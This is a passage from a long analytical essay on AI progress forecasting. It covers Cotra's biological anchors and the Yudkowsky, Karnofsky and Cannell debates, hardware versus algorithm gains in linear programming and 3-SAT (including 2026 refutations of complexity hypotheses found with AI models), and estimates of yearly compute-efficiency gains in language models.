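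Yudkowsky's argument from evolution starts from the large amount of energy that brain tissue uses. Natural selection enlarges a brain only while the extra tissue leads to enough additional surviving offspring to make up for that energy. The brains of human ancestors kept growing for a long time. When he announced the report on LessWrong, Yudkowsky wrote that this growth is evidence of rising marginal returns on brain size, presumably because the wiring of the tissue had improved through evolution. He warned against treating the growth as a direct measure of how much intelligence a larger brain gives. In the report he added that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so each gain had not required exponentially more evolutionary search.

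If that is right, Dettmers's rule that linear progress needs exponential resources has at least one important exception, though nobody knows how to place the three species on a common scale. The inference about wiring is less secure. Dettmers's point about cooking suggests another cause, since calories that were easier to get would make a larger brain worth having even if its wiring never changed. Yudkowsky's own explanation also counts against the hope that ideas will replace hardware. If better wiring made each additional gram of brain more valuable, an AI method that worked the same way would make developers want more chips.

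### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom put the question into one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, whether people or the system itself supplies it. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving the system. Suppose an AI does all the work on itself, so that optimization power equals its intelligence, I. What happens next depends on recalcitrance, R:

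- If R is constant, the rate of change is proportional to I, and intelligence grows exponentially.
- If R rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out, and intelligence rises by the same amount every year.
- If R falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate of change is proportional to I². Each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the formula gives infinite intelligence at a finite date.

The formula therefore allows for anything from an explosion to a slow climb, and it provides no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. Evidence from other industries is mixed. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* notes that in many industries costs have fallen exponentially while production grew exponentially, with production doubling faster than costs halved. Steady progress in those industries came with rapidly growing effort, so it doesn't show that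 the work was getting easier.

Economists have a version of the formula that researchers can compare with data. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, A is the multiplier that algorithms add to training compute, and E is the compute spent on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, with β and λ both above zero

β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find as A rises, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. If E stays fixed, the percentage growth of A slows, so a developer has to increase E exponentially to keep algorithms improving at a steady percentage rate. This is close to Dettmers's rule, and it follows from replacing Bostrom's optimization power with experimental compute. In this model, a thousand brilliant researchers with no chips would achieve nothing, though they might achieve a great deal in Bostrom's formula.

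### What Cotra counted

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She put the brain's computation at around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She allowed a transformative model ten times as much, 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, because the designs of 2020 seemed less refined than the brain. A subjective second is the time in which a model handles as much data as a person does in one second. She estimated from the usual ratio of computation to parameters in neural networks that such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

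Training it takes far more compute than running it:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per horizon × number of horizons

The effective horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It may be a second for predicting the next word, but could be months for a skill like running a long project. The number of horizons needed for training rises with the number of parameters, at a rate Cotra took from experiments with existing networks. The middle of her medium range is about 30,000 subjective seconds, a little over eight hours, and one horizon of that length takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Her median estimate for training compute in this range is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, enough for about 10¹⁴ horizons, or 100 billion years of subjective experience. She called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

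Cotra combined three versions of this estimate with three others that also start from biology. In a later guide to the report, Epoch AI gives these medians and weights, all assuming the algorithms of 2020:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs by age 32, with adjustments | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Horizons of 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds | 10³² | 15% |
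| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Horizons of 1,000 to a million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Horizons of a million to a billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low. Her adjustments to the anchors relied heavily on judgement, as with the lifetime anchor. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years. She raised this figure because human engineering usually falls short of nature, and because a low estimate would have implied that systems already built in 2020 might be transformative. Training GPT-4 later took about twenty times the unadjusted figure, without an effect comparable to that of the Industrial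 Revolution.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* reached upper limits of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP by working from calories and from brain energy. Both are within a factor of five or so of Cotra's number. That supports her estimate, but it doesn't show that evolution has much to do with how people build AI. Her combined range was still huge, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* describes it as giving some real probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

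### From compute to a date

Cotra then estimated when anyone could afford this much compute. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors. Chip prices would halve every 2.5 years and level off in the 2070s, after falling about a millionfold. The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

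Cotra's figure for 2025 was 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithmic progress also halves the compute required every 2.5 years, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year until spending reaches its cap. Under those assumptions, the medium-horizon model becomes affordable in the mid-2040s and the long-horizon model about a decade later. With all the anchors weighted together, her model gave an 8% chance of an affordable transformative model before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had.

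Cotra's forecast includes a budget, a price for chips, limits on both, and a slow rate of improvement for ideas, so it would be unfair to say it considers only ideas. It was also influential. *Biological Anchors* explains that Open Philanthropy had $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety, and commissioned the report to inform its decisions.

### Yudkowsky's objection

A year later Yudkowsky (2021), one of the rationalists' founders, attacked the report for giving too little weight to ideas. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argued that the date of AGI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the available hardware, but they can hardly measure the knowledge and know almost nothing about how much hardware each level of it requires. A biological estimate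 is an estimate of how much computation evolution needed, and evolution's methods were quite unlike any engineer's.

Yudkowsky's historical example was Hans Moravec, a roboticist who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second and that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator supercomputer had passed 10¹³ operations per second by 2002, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky compared Moravec's method to predicting that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, the power the brain uses. Brains and computers use energy so differently that comparing their power use is worthless for predicting AGI, and he thought the same was true of computation.

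Cotra's model does include better algorithms, by assuming that the computing power needed for a given task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky responded by applying that rate to the past. It implies that researchers with only the methods of 2006 could have built a program that played professional-level Go by using 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo, the first program to play that well. He found that absurd, because in 2006 nobody knew how to train networks with many layers. The 2007 winner of a progress award in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because a single larger model would hardly have helped. If older methods can't use extra hardware, it can't replace a new idea, and assuming a steady rate of halving hides such cases.

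### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, answered that most of this criticism missed what the report was for. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he used the estimates as a loose upper limit. He reasoned that by the time a developer could afford the brute-force route, someone would probably have taken it or a cheaper one. Cotra had made the same point, and expected her model to be too optimistic about the next few years and too pessimistic about the distant future.

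A limit of this kind holds only if the brute-force route works. Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't, and that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something close to existing designs, with decades of added innovation, was a strong candidate to succeed. Yudkowsky conceded that his own case was inconsistent, because he couldn't easily call the estimate both uninformative and predictably too late. He settled on saying that people could learn very little from the method and that, separately, he expected AGI sooner than the estimate.

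Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, took a position between them. He kept Cotra's framework but replaced its six anchors with his own estimate of the compute required. He also thought her rate of algorithmic progress was too slow, because it covered ordinary refinements and left out the important ideas that arrive perhaps once a decade.

### Cannell on the efficiency of the brain

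Yudkowsky had also claimed that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, which would leave engineers enormous room to do better. Jacob Cannell disputed this on LessWrong, most directly in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. He argued that a synapse does something closer to an analog multiplication than to flipping one bit, so Landauer's limit for a single bit is the wrong comparison. Sending signals along the brain's wiring also takes much of the energy. Accounting for both energy uses, Cannell concluded that the brain is already near the physical limits of efficiency, and that redesigning its hardware would not be enough to make an AI vastly more powerful.

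Cannell, who is part of the rationalist community, makes the same argument about moving data as Dettmers. If Cannell is right, it is less plausible that an AI could far outperform the brain on the same energy, as Yudkowsky pictured, and the brain is a somewhat better guide to hardware than Yudkowsky allowed. The argument doesn't limit an AI's total computation, since a 100-megawatt data center draws as much power as five million brains. The brain's hardware could also be efficient without its learning methods being efficient, and Yudkowsky expected most of the improvement to come from better learning methods.

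### How the assumptions look in 2026

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, revisits Cotra's forecast using a 2025 scorecard by John Crox. Crox assessed Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which added AI's help with its own development and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. According to data from Epoch AI, physical training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithms had added a factor of 3.0, for combined growth of 10.7-fold a year. The post puts combined growth in the earlier forecasts at only 3.6-fold a year, including a factor of 1.3 from algorithms.

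Small differences in yearly growth compound over increases in compute this large. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and a model near the middle of Cotra's range needs around 10³⁵, twelve orders of magnitude more. Closing that gap takes nearly 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but less than 12 at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030, a forecast that still depends on the biological estimates Yudkowsky rejected.

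On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth. That share is uncertain, because Cotra's own settings for the years after 2025 imply growth of about 2.5-fold rather than 3.6-fold. If the gap is measured from 2.5-fold, algorithms account for slightly more than half of it, and faster growth in physical compute accounts for the rest.

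Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at a transformative model that nobody has built. Even the 16-month figure implies efficiency gains of only about 1.7-fold a year, so her adjustment explains only part of the error. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* blames the choice of task, since measured progress can differ tenfold between an easy task and a hard one, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

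Cotra's forecasts of spending were much better. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her assumptions with those of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Their median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, against her $1 billion for 2025. The scorecard shows that she was close on both spending and chip prices. Cotra, who took hardware seriously, anticipated the building boom that the superforecasters missed.

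By Epoch AI's figures, better algorithms supplied a little under half of the growth in effective compute, again measured in orders of magnitude, and physical compute supplied the rest. Little of the algorithmic progress looks like the sudden break Yudkowsky expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the one notable shift since Cotra's forecast came around 2024, when developers began to let models calculate for longer before answering, and judges it too small to count as a new paradigm. Yudkowsky had also doubted that mixtures of experts were a promising approach, but many leading models now use them. His broader prediction has held up better. He expected AI to arrive before 2050 because either existing methods would succeed early or researchers would find better ones, and so far existing methods have succeeded early.

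The debate with Hanson also has no clear winner. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3, which is the kind of progress Hanson expected. But the transformer is a simple idea that works across many subjects, and Yudkowsky admitted in 2021 that general designs had needed less adjustment for each field than even he had claimed when arguing with Hanson. Still, no single project has used such an idea to get far ahead of the others. The transformer's developers published it, competitors adopted it, and the leading labs then spent billions of dollars on chips to run it.

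## Linear programming and 3-SAT: better algorithms outside machine learning

Researchers in older branches of computing have for decades compared the gains from better algorithms with the gains from faster machines. The comparison is easier for them than for people who study AI because many of their problems have exact answers, so two programs that solve the same problem differ mainly in how long they take. Old programs also often still run on new computers, so researchers can measure the two kinds of progress separately.

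### A 43-million-fold speed-up

The best-known figure comes from linear programming. A linear program is a problem of finding the best plan, such as the cheapest production schedule, when the cost and every constraint are weighted sums of the quantities to choose. The constraints define a many-sided shape, and the simplex algorithm moves through it towards the optimal point. The Computing Community Consortium traces the algorithm to George Dantzig's work in the late 1940s.

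*Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report to the US president from his council of science and technology advisers (PCAST), includes an example from Martin Grötschel, an optimization expert in Berlin. One production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. In 2003 it could be solved in roughly a minute, about 43 million times faster. PCAST credits faster processors with a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms with roughly 43,000.

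The two factors multiply. By this account, the 1988 algorithm would have needed about 30 days on a 2003 computer, and the 2003 algorithm about 17 hours on a 1988 computer, if the model had fitted into its memory. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms supplied about 60% of the gain. The starting figure of 82 years must be an extrapolation, since nobody ran the computation for that long.

PCAST offered this as "just one example", and someone answering on the question-and-answer page *Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware* complains that a popular version of the claim leaves out that context. One model is weak evidence about linear programming in general, and even weaker evidence about computing as a whole. A new algorithm may suit that model unusually well, and people tend to choose examples that show large improvements.

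Robert Bixby, who wrote the commercial solver CPLEX, recalls comparing his own code with an established program, XMP, in the mid-1980s and finding that his ran about twice as fast on much of a shared set of test problems (Bixby 2002). Slides from Gurobi (2017), a solver company that Bixby later co-founded, describe tests that isolated the effect of software by using the same 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 for the whole timeline, starting with the first CPLEX from 1988.

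*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) recounts that Bixby and his colleagues found machines and algorithms contributed equally between 1987 and 2001, each giving about a thousandfold speedup. Together they make a millionfold gain, enough to cut a year's calculation to about half a minute. Grötschel's estimate for nearly the same period has the same machine factor, but its algorithmic factor is about 43 times larger.

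Part of that gain came from barrier methods, a new approach that became popular in the 1990s after a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar. According to the Gurobi slides, simplex programs unexpectedly kept pace with them. Programmers were still making large improvements to the simplex method forty years after it was invented.

### Surveys of many algorithms

Katja Grace gathered data on six fields for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted evidence on Yudkowsky's question about returns on reinvested thinking. MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* lists the fields:

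- SAT solvers, which are programs for a family of logic puzzles
- chess and Go programs
- physics simulations
- factoring of whole numbers
- mixed-integer programming, a form of linear programming in which some quantities must be whole numbers
- some forms of machine learning

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If that compares growth rates, algorithms contributed a further 10- to 100-fold improvement in the time hardware improved 100-fold. Most improvements were small and added up to fairly smooth progress over the years, much as Hanson would have expected.

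Grace described the data as often noisy, and she didn't choose the fields at random. AI Impacts, a research group that summarizes her findings, notes that mixed-integer programming attracted attention because its performance had improved, while progress on other optimization problems was less consistent.

There's also no obvious reason why ideas and chips should improve at similar rates. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, Hanson suggested that there are always plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, but most are hard to explore on existing machines, so better hardware lets researchers try more of them. He proposed testing this by looking at what happened after chips stopped getting much faster at doing one step after another but kept getting better at doing many steps at once. If better hardware drives progress in algorithms, those that work in parallel should keep improving at the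 old rate while the others slow down. If Hanson is right, some of the progress that Grace credited to algorithms also depended on better machines.

Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of MIT studied a much larger sample, 113 algorithm families, for *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021). Each family consists of the algorithms that solve one problem. An earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, covers only algorithms that guarantee an exact solution and lists 25 in the family for sorting a list. In a later research brief, Sherry and Thompson (2022) reported drawing on 57 textbooks and nearly 1,140 research papers. They compared formulas for how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, so they didn't have to time any programs.

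Sorting shows how much such a formula can matter. Bubble sort takes on the order of n² steps to sort n items, or 10¹² for a million items. Merge sort takes about n × log₂ n steps, or 2 × 10⁷ for a million items, which is 50,000 times fewer. The advantage is only about 100 times for a thousand items, but more than 30 million times for a billion. Thompson says in MIT News' *How quickly do algorithms improve* that at billions or trillions of data points, better algorithms matter substantially more than better hardware.

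About half of the 113 families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved enough to change how and where people could use them. For problems of moderate size, better algorithms helped users at least as much as better hardware did in between 30% and 43% of the families.

Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings*, which presents the same research, gives examples for inputs of a million items. Algorithms for finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum improved much faster than chips did, but algorithms for building a self-balancing tree (a structure that keeps data quick to search) did not. Algorithm Wiki concludes that a handful of case studies is unlikely to represent the whole field when the differences are this wide. This limitation applies to Grötschel's model and, to some extent, to Grace's six fields.

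The study also leaves out some kinds of progress. Formulas for how running time grows with problem size can miss gains from the kind of careful engineering that made simplex programs faster. The study also covers only algorithms that give exact answers, which excludes neural networks, so their efficiency gains have to be measured separately.

### Three assumed limits

Some algorithms stopped improving because they were already optimal, meaning that no method could make the number of steps grow more slowly with the size of the input. According to the abstract of *Algorithm Improvement*, a later keynote on this research, this is true of nearly two-thirds of the problems. For many other problems, nobody could prove such a limit, so theorists assumed one and worked out what would follow. Three of these assumptions were disproved in October 2026.

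| Problem | Assumed minimum number of steps | New result |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM: do any three of n numbers add up to zero? | about n² | n^1.9992 |
| All-pairs shortest paths: how far apart is every pair of points in a network of n points? | about n³ | n^2.9995 |
| 3-SAT: can n on/off switches satisfy a list of rules, each about at most three switches? | 2^(δn), for some fixed δ above zero | 2^(C × n × log log n ÷ √log n), for some constant C |

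Each hypothesis was a claim about every possible algorithm. For 3SUM and shortest paths, the assumed minimum running time was roughly that of the standard methods. Decades of research had improved on those methods only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*, refuted both hypotheses with one algorithm. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Theorists already knew how to reduce 3SUM and shortest paths to a problem about triangles in a network, which amounts to computing selected entries of a product of two matrices. The new algorithm starts from Don Coppersmith's 1982 method for computing the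 whole product and skips the operations that contribute only to entries that were not selected.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams had previously tried similar approaches with other matrix identities and failed. The main ingredients were more than forty years old, so a lack of faster chips to run the algorithm hadn't held back the advance, although the AI model that found it needed many such chips. The result quickly extended to other problems. Theorists had built conversions between problems to show that many were as hard as 3SUM or shortest paths, and each conversion now turns the new algorithm into a faster method for another problem, such as comparing tree-shaped data like the folded structures of RNA.

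The hypothesis about 3-SAT was more famous. Trying every setting of n switches takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 switches. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which improvements such as 2^(n/2) or 2^(n/10) could exist but the exponent must always stay above some fixed fraction of n. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it separately. OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October, and the company checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* (2026). In the new algorithms, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, but extremely slowly.

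*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods with a puzzle small enough to check by hand. The puzzle has three switches and two rules. Switch 1 or switch 2 must be on, and switch 2 or switch 3 must be on. Five of the eight possible settings obey both rules. A program can't find this number by counting the settings that obey each rule separately and multiplying the counts, because the rules share switch 2.

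The method avoids this by replacing switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. The count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts. One part has three good settings and the other has one, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope is −2, so the program can work back from 3 at T = 1 to 5 at T = 0, the answer to the original puzzle.

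Splitting a large puzzle greatly reduces the work. Two independent groups of 50 switches have 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings to try, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for all the switches together. Hard puzzles are difficult to split, and finding the slopes takes a lot of computation because they again involve switches from different groups. Most of the difficulty in the proof is keeping the work for all these steps well below 2ⁿ at once.

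Much of the theory that relied on the hypothesis needs only a small correction. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an assumption from 1990 that the new algorithms don't contradict. It rules out solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any c below 1, such as 0.99. They show that many earlier results still hold under this weaker assumption with slightly lower exponents, including the difficulty of colouring a network with three colours so that no two linked points match.

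Within weeks, others used the refutation to prove new theorems. In *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, Strassle (2026) proved that an ordinary computer needs less than exponential time to imitate a nondeterministic one, an idealized machine that explores many possible next steps at once.

### How much time the new algorithms save

The gain for 3SUM is easy to work out. For a billion numbers, the old step count divided by the new one is:

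n² ÷ n^1.9992 = n^0.0008 = (10⁹)^0.0008 ≈ 1.017

The new algorithm therefore saves about 1.6% of the steps. At a billion steps a second, the old method would run for nearly 32 years and the new one would finish about six months sooner. This assumes that the two formulas have the same constant factor. If the new algorithm needed 2% more work per unit of its formula, the saving would disappear, and a method based on elaborate matrix multiplication almost certainly needs far more than that. Ignoring constant factors, the new algorithm would halve the time only when the input contained about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

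The other versions do little better at realistic sizes. For shortest paths in a network of a million points, they save about 0.7%. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also give a randomized version of 3SUM for real numbers with an exponent of 1.998, which saves about 4% on a billion numbers.

OpenAI's paper doesn't state the constant C in its 3-SAT bound, so readers can't tell how large a puzzle must be before the bound beats trying every setting. When the number of rules per switch is limited, OpenAI has a slightly better bound, with an exponent of C × n ÷ √ln n. This exponent is smaller than n only if √ln n is larger than C. If C were 10, the puzzle would need more than e¹⁰⁰ switches, or about 10⁴³, before this bound beat trying every setting.

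Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's proof and got a value of about 600,000 for random puzzles of the hardest kind. They also found that, for every puzzle with a limited number of rules per switch, the proof guarantees no gain until the total number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits.

A program can run faster than its guarantee, but that doesn't make OpenAI's main algorithm practical. Majdoddin (2026) notes in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that it tries every setting for puzzles with fewer than about 2^(10 billion) switches. Both papers state plainly that neither company meant its algorithm for practical use.

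Anthropic's algorithm becomes faster than existing methods at a much smaller size, though one still far beyond any real puzzle. For puzzles with one rule per switch, Majdoddin estimated that it overtakes the best existing methods at about 2^33,858 rules. Working with Claude, he lowered that figure to about 2^420, or 10^126, in a paper dated four days after the companies announced their results. His estimate for 3-SAT in general is still 2^(8.6 billion) switches. He also proved that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can beat existing methods on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 switches, however well its constants are tuned, so a usable version would need another new idea.

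In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, called its refutation a theoretical result but thought it could lead to much more efficient computing in many settings. Impagliazzo, another of the theorists closest to the hypothesis, expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field. On the figures so far, Impagliazzo is right, and Williams's hope depends on algorithms nobody has found yet.

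The refutations weaken any argument that treats a long lack of progress as proof of a limit. Dettmers expects variations on a known idea to add little, and 3SUM looked like a good example until a variation on a 1982 algorithm broke the barrier. He could fairly answer that a 1.6% gain is little. Ideas can replace chips only if they save machine time, and the three refutations save essentially none at the problem sizes people work with.

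In linear programming, by contrast, programmers cut running times about a thousandfold without overturning a famous conjecture. People with a real 3-SAT problem will also keep using practical solvers like those Grace surveyed. These often solve large problems quickly, because the hypothesis was about the worst cases and most real problems are easier.

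## How much less computing AI models need each year

A linear program has an exact solution, but a language model's predictions and test scores improve by degrees, partly because developers add compute and partly because they find better methods. Anyone measuring algorithmic progress therefore has to choose a level of performance and compare how much compute developers needed to reach it in different years.

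### Two methods of measurement

The simplest method needs only two models that reach the chosen level, with their dates and training compute:

yearly gain = (compute at the first date ÷ compute at the second date)^(1 ÷ years between them)

Hernandez and Brown used this method in their study of image recognition, which Cotra relied on. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that they found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed between 2012 and 2019. That works out to about 1.7-fold a year.

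This method works only when several models land on nearly the same score and someone knows how much compute each one took. The alternative is to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it learns from. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. To allow for better methods, researchers let every parameter and every token count for more as the years pass:

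loss = E + A ÷ (N × gᵗ)^α + B ÷ (D × hᵗ)^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the number of years since the starting date. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A, B, α and β describe how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as models and datasets grow. The researchers want to find g and h, the yearly growth factors.

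Suppose the parameters needed to reach a given loss fall by a factor of g = 1.5 each year, and the training tokens needed fall by a factor of h = 2. In the first year, a developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP at six FLOP per parameter per token. A year later, a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens reaches the same loss with 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The compute needed has fallen by a factor of g × h = 3.

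Anson Ho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to hundreds of language models in 2024. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite a total reduction of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, and note that Moore's law would have given only a 32-fold improvement over ten years.

Such a fit cannot easily separate the effects of better methods from those of better hardware, because the two improved together. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill found in 2025 that correcting for this could make the estimated gain about ten times smaller.

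Both methods also count more than algorithms in the narrow sense. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* favors the term "software progress" because better training data also reduces the compute needed. But the methods miss some engineering work. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard to keep utilization steady as chips get faster and clusters grow. If a company does this while its training runs get larger, an outsider will see growth in compute and no algorithmic progress, even though the growth depended on a lot of clever software.

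### Sixfold a year

Epoch AI's figure of sixfold a year comes from a later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used test scores instead of loss. Because models soon score close to 100% on individual tests, the study combined 38 tests and 179 models on a single scale. It gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and assumed that a model scores 50% when the two are equal, with an S-shaped curve above and below that point. It then found the capabilities and difficulties that best matched 1,324 actual scores.

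To separate methods from compute, they used this formula:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they worked out b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The yearly fall in the compute requirement follows:

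e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

A small change in k changes the estimate a lot because k is in an exponent. The estimate is about 4-fold a year based on Llama 2 alone and about 20-fold based on Llama 3.1 alone. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they also include statistical uncertainty, their estimates range from no gain to 50-fold a year.

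They also estimated k from every model with known compute, instead of from model families. This gave 2.7- to 3.5-fold a year, but the method tends to attribute the effect of better methods to compute. Directly comparing models of similar capability gave anything from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. Such comparisons can be very misleading over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a monthly trend would imply a gain of 5¹², or over 200 million-fold, in a year.

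A sixfold yearly reduction in the computing AI models need is therefore a reasonable central estimate, with very wide error bars. This evidence doesn't strongly support a forecast that works at sixfold a year but fails at threefold.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Falling compute requirements measure how much less computing developers need to reproduce existing capabilities. People who forecast superintelligence usually care more about the frontier, where developers are trying to do something for the first time. Efficiency may improve at a different rate there, because developers who are catching up know that the goal is achievable and can often use the leading model to train their own. In distillation, for example, a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, but the compute used to train the larger model usually isn't counted towards the smaller one's total. Ho and colleagues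 excluded known distilled models for this reason, though companies often don't disclose distillation.

Their formula also gives an estimate for frontier models, whose capabilities rose by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With compute held fixed, better methods would have added around 0.3 units a year, a little over half of that progress. A lab that stopped adding compute would therefore have progressed at slightly more than half speed, assuming it could have found the same methods without additional chips.

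A LessWrong writer looked only at catching up and got much higher rates, of 16- to 60-fold a year. The writer tracked the least compute that any model had used to pass each of a series of score thresholds on an index of AI tests. Gaps in the data and the timing of releases inflated some of these rates. For the lowest thresholds, the series began with GPT-4, a very large model, although GPT-3.5 Turbo had already passed the first threshold with an unknown amount of compute. Starting with a model that used more compute than necessary makes the later fall look steeper. At one of the higher thresholds, the rate was extreme partly because Grok 3, which was trained with a lot of compute, came out about a week before an Anthropic model that used less. If they had come out in the opposite order, Grok 3 would not have counted, and the fall would have been smaller.

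Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, raised a more basic objection. People measure catch-up progress to learn what a given benefit costs, and training compute used to be a good proxy for that cost. It is now a worse proxy because reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, move much of the cost to inference. If a model takes a tenth as much compute to train but writes fifty times as many tokens for each answer, a heavy user may pay more.

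Shah accepted that inference for most of today's tasks is so cheap that its cost would hardly matter if those tasks were catastrophically dangerous. But he thought models were still far from doing tasks that dangerous, and that researchers should study the hardest tasks that are economically useful now, where the cost of inference does matter. He seems right about the price of using AI. The high rates still help us judge how small a developer could be and still train a capable model, though distillation probably accounts for some of them.

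### What the individual improvements add up to

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. For each change in method, they estimated a compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and the new method needs C ÷ f(C), the gain is f(C). Because the gain is a function of C, it can differ between small and large training runs. In most earlier studies, researchers had assumed it was the same for both.

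They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one improvement from a modern design and measure how much worse it gets. Their test model was a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Most of the gains were modest:

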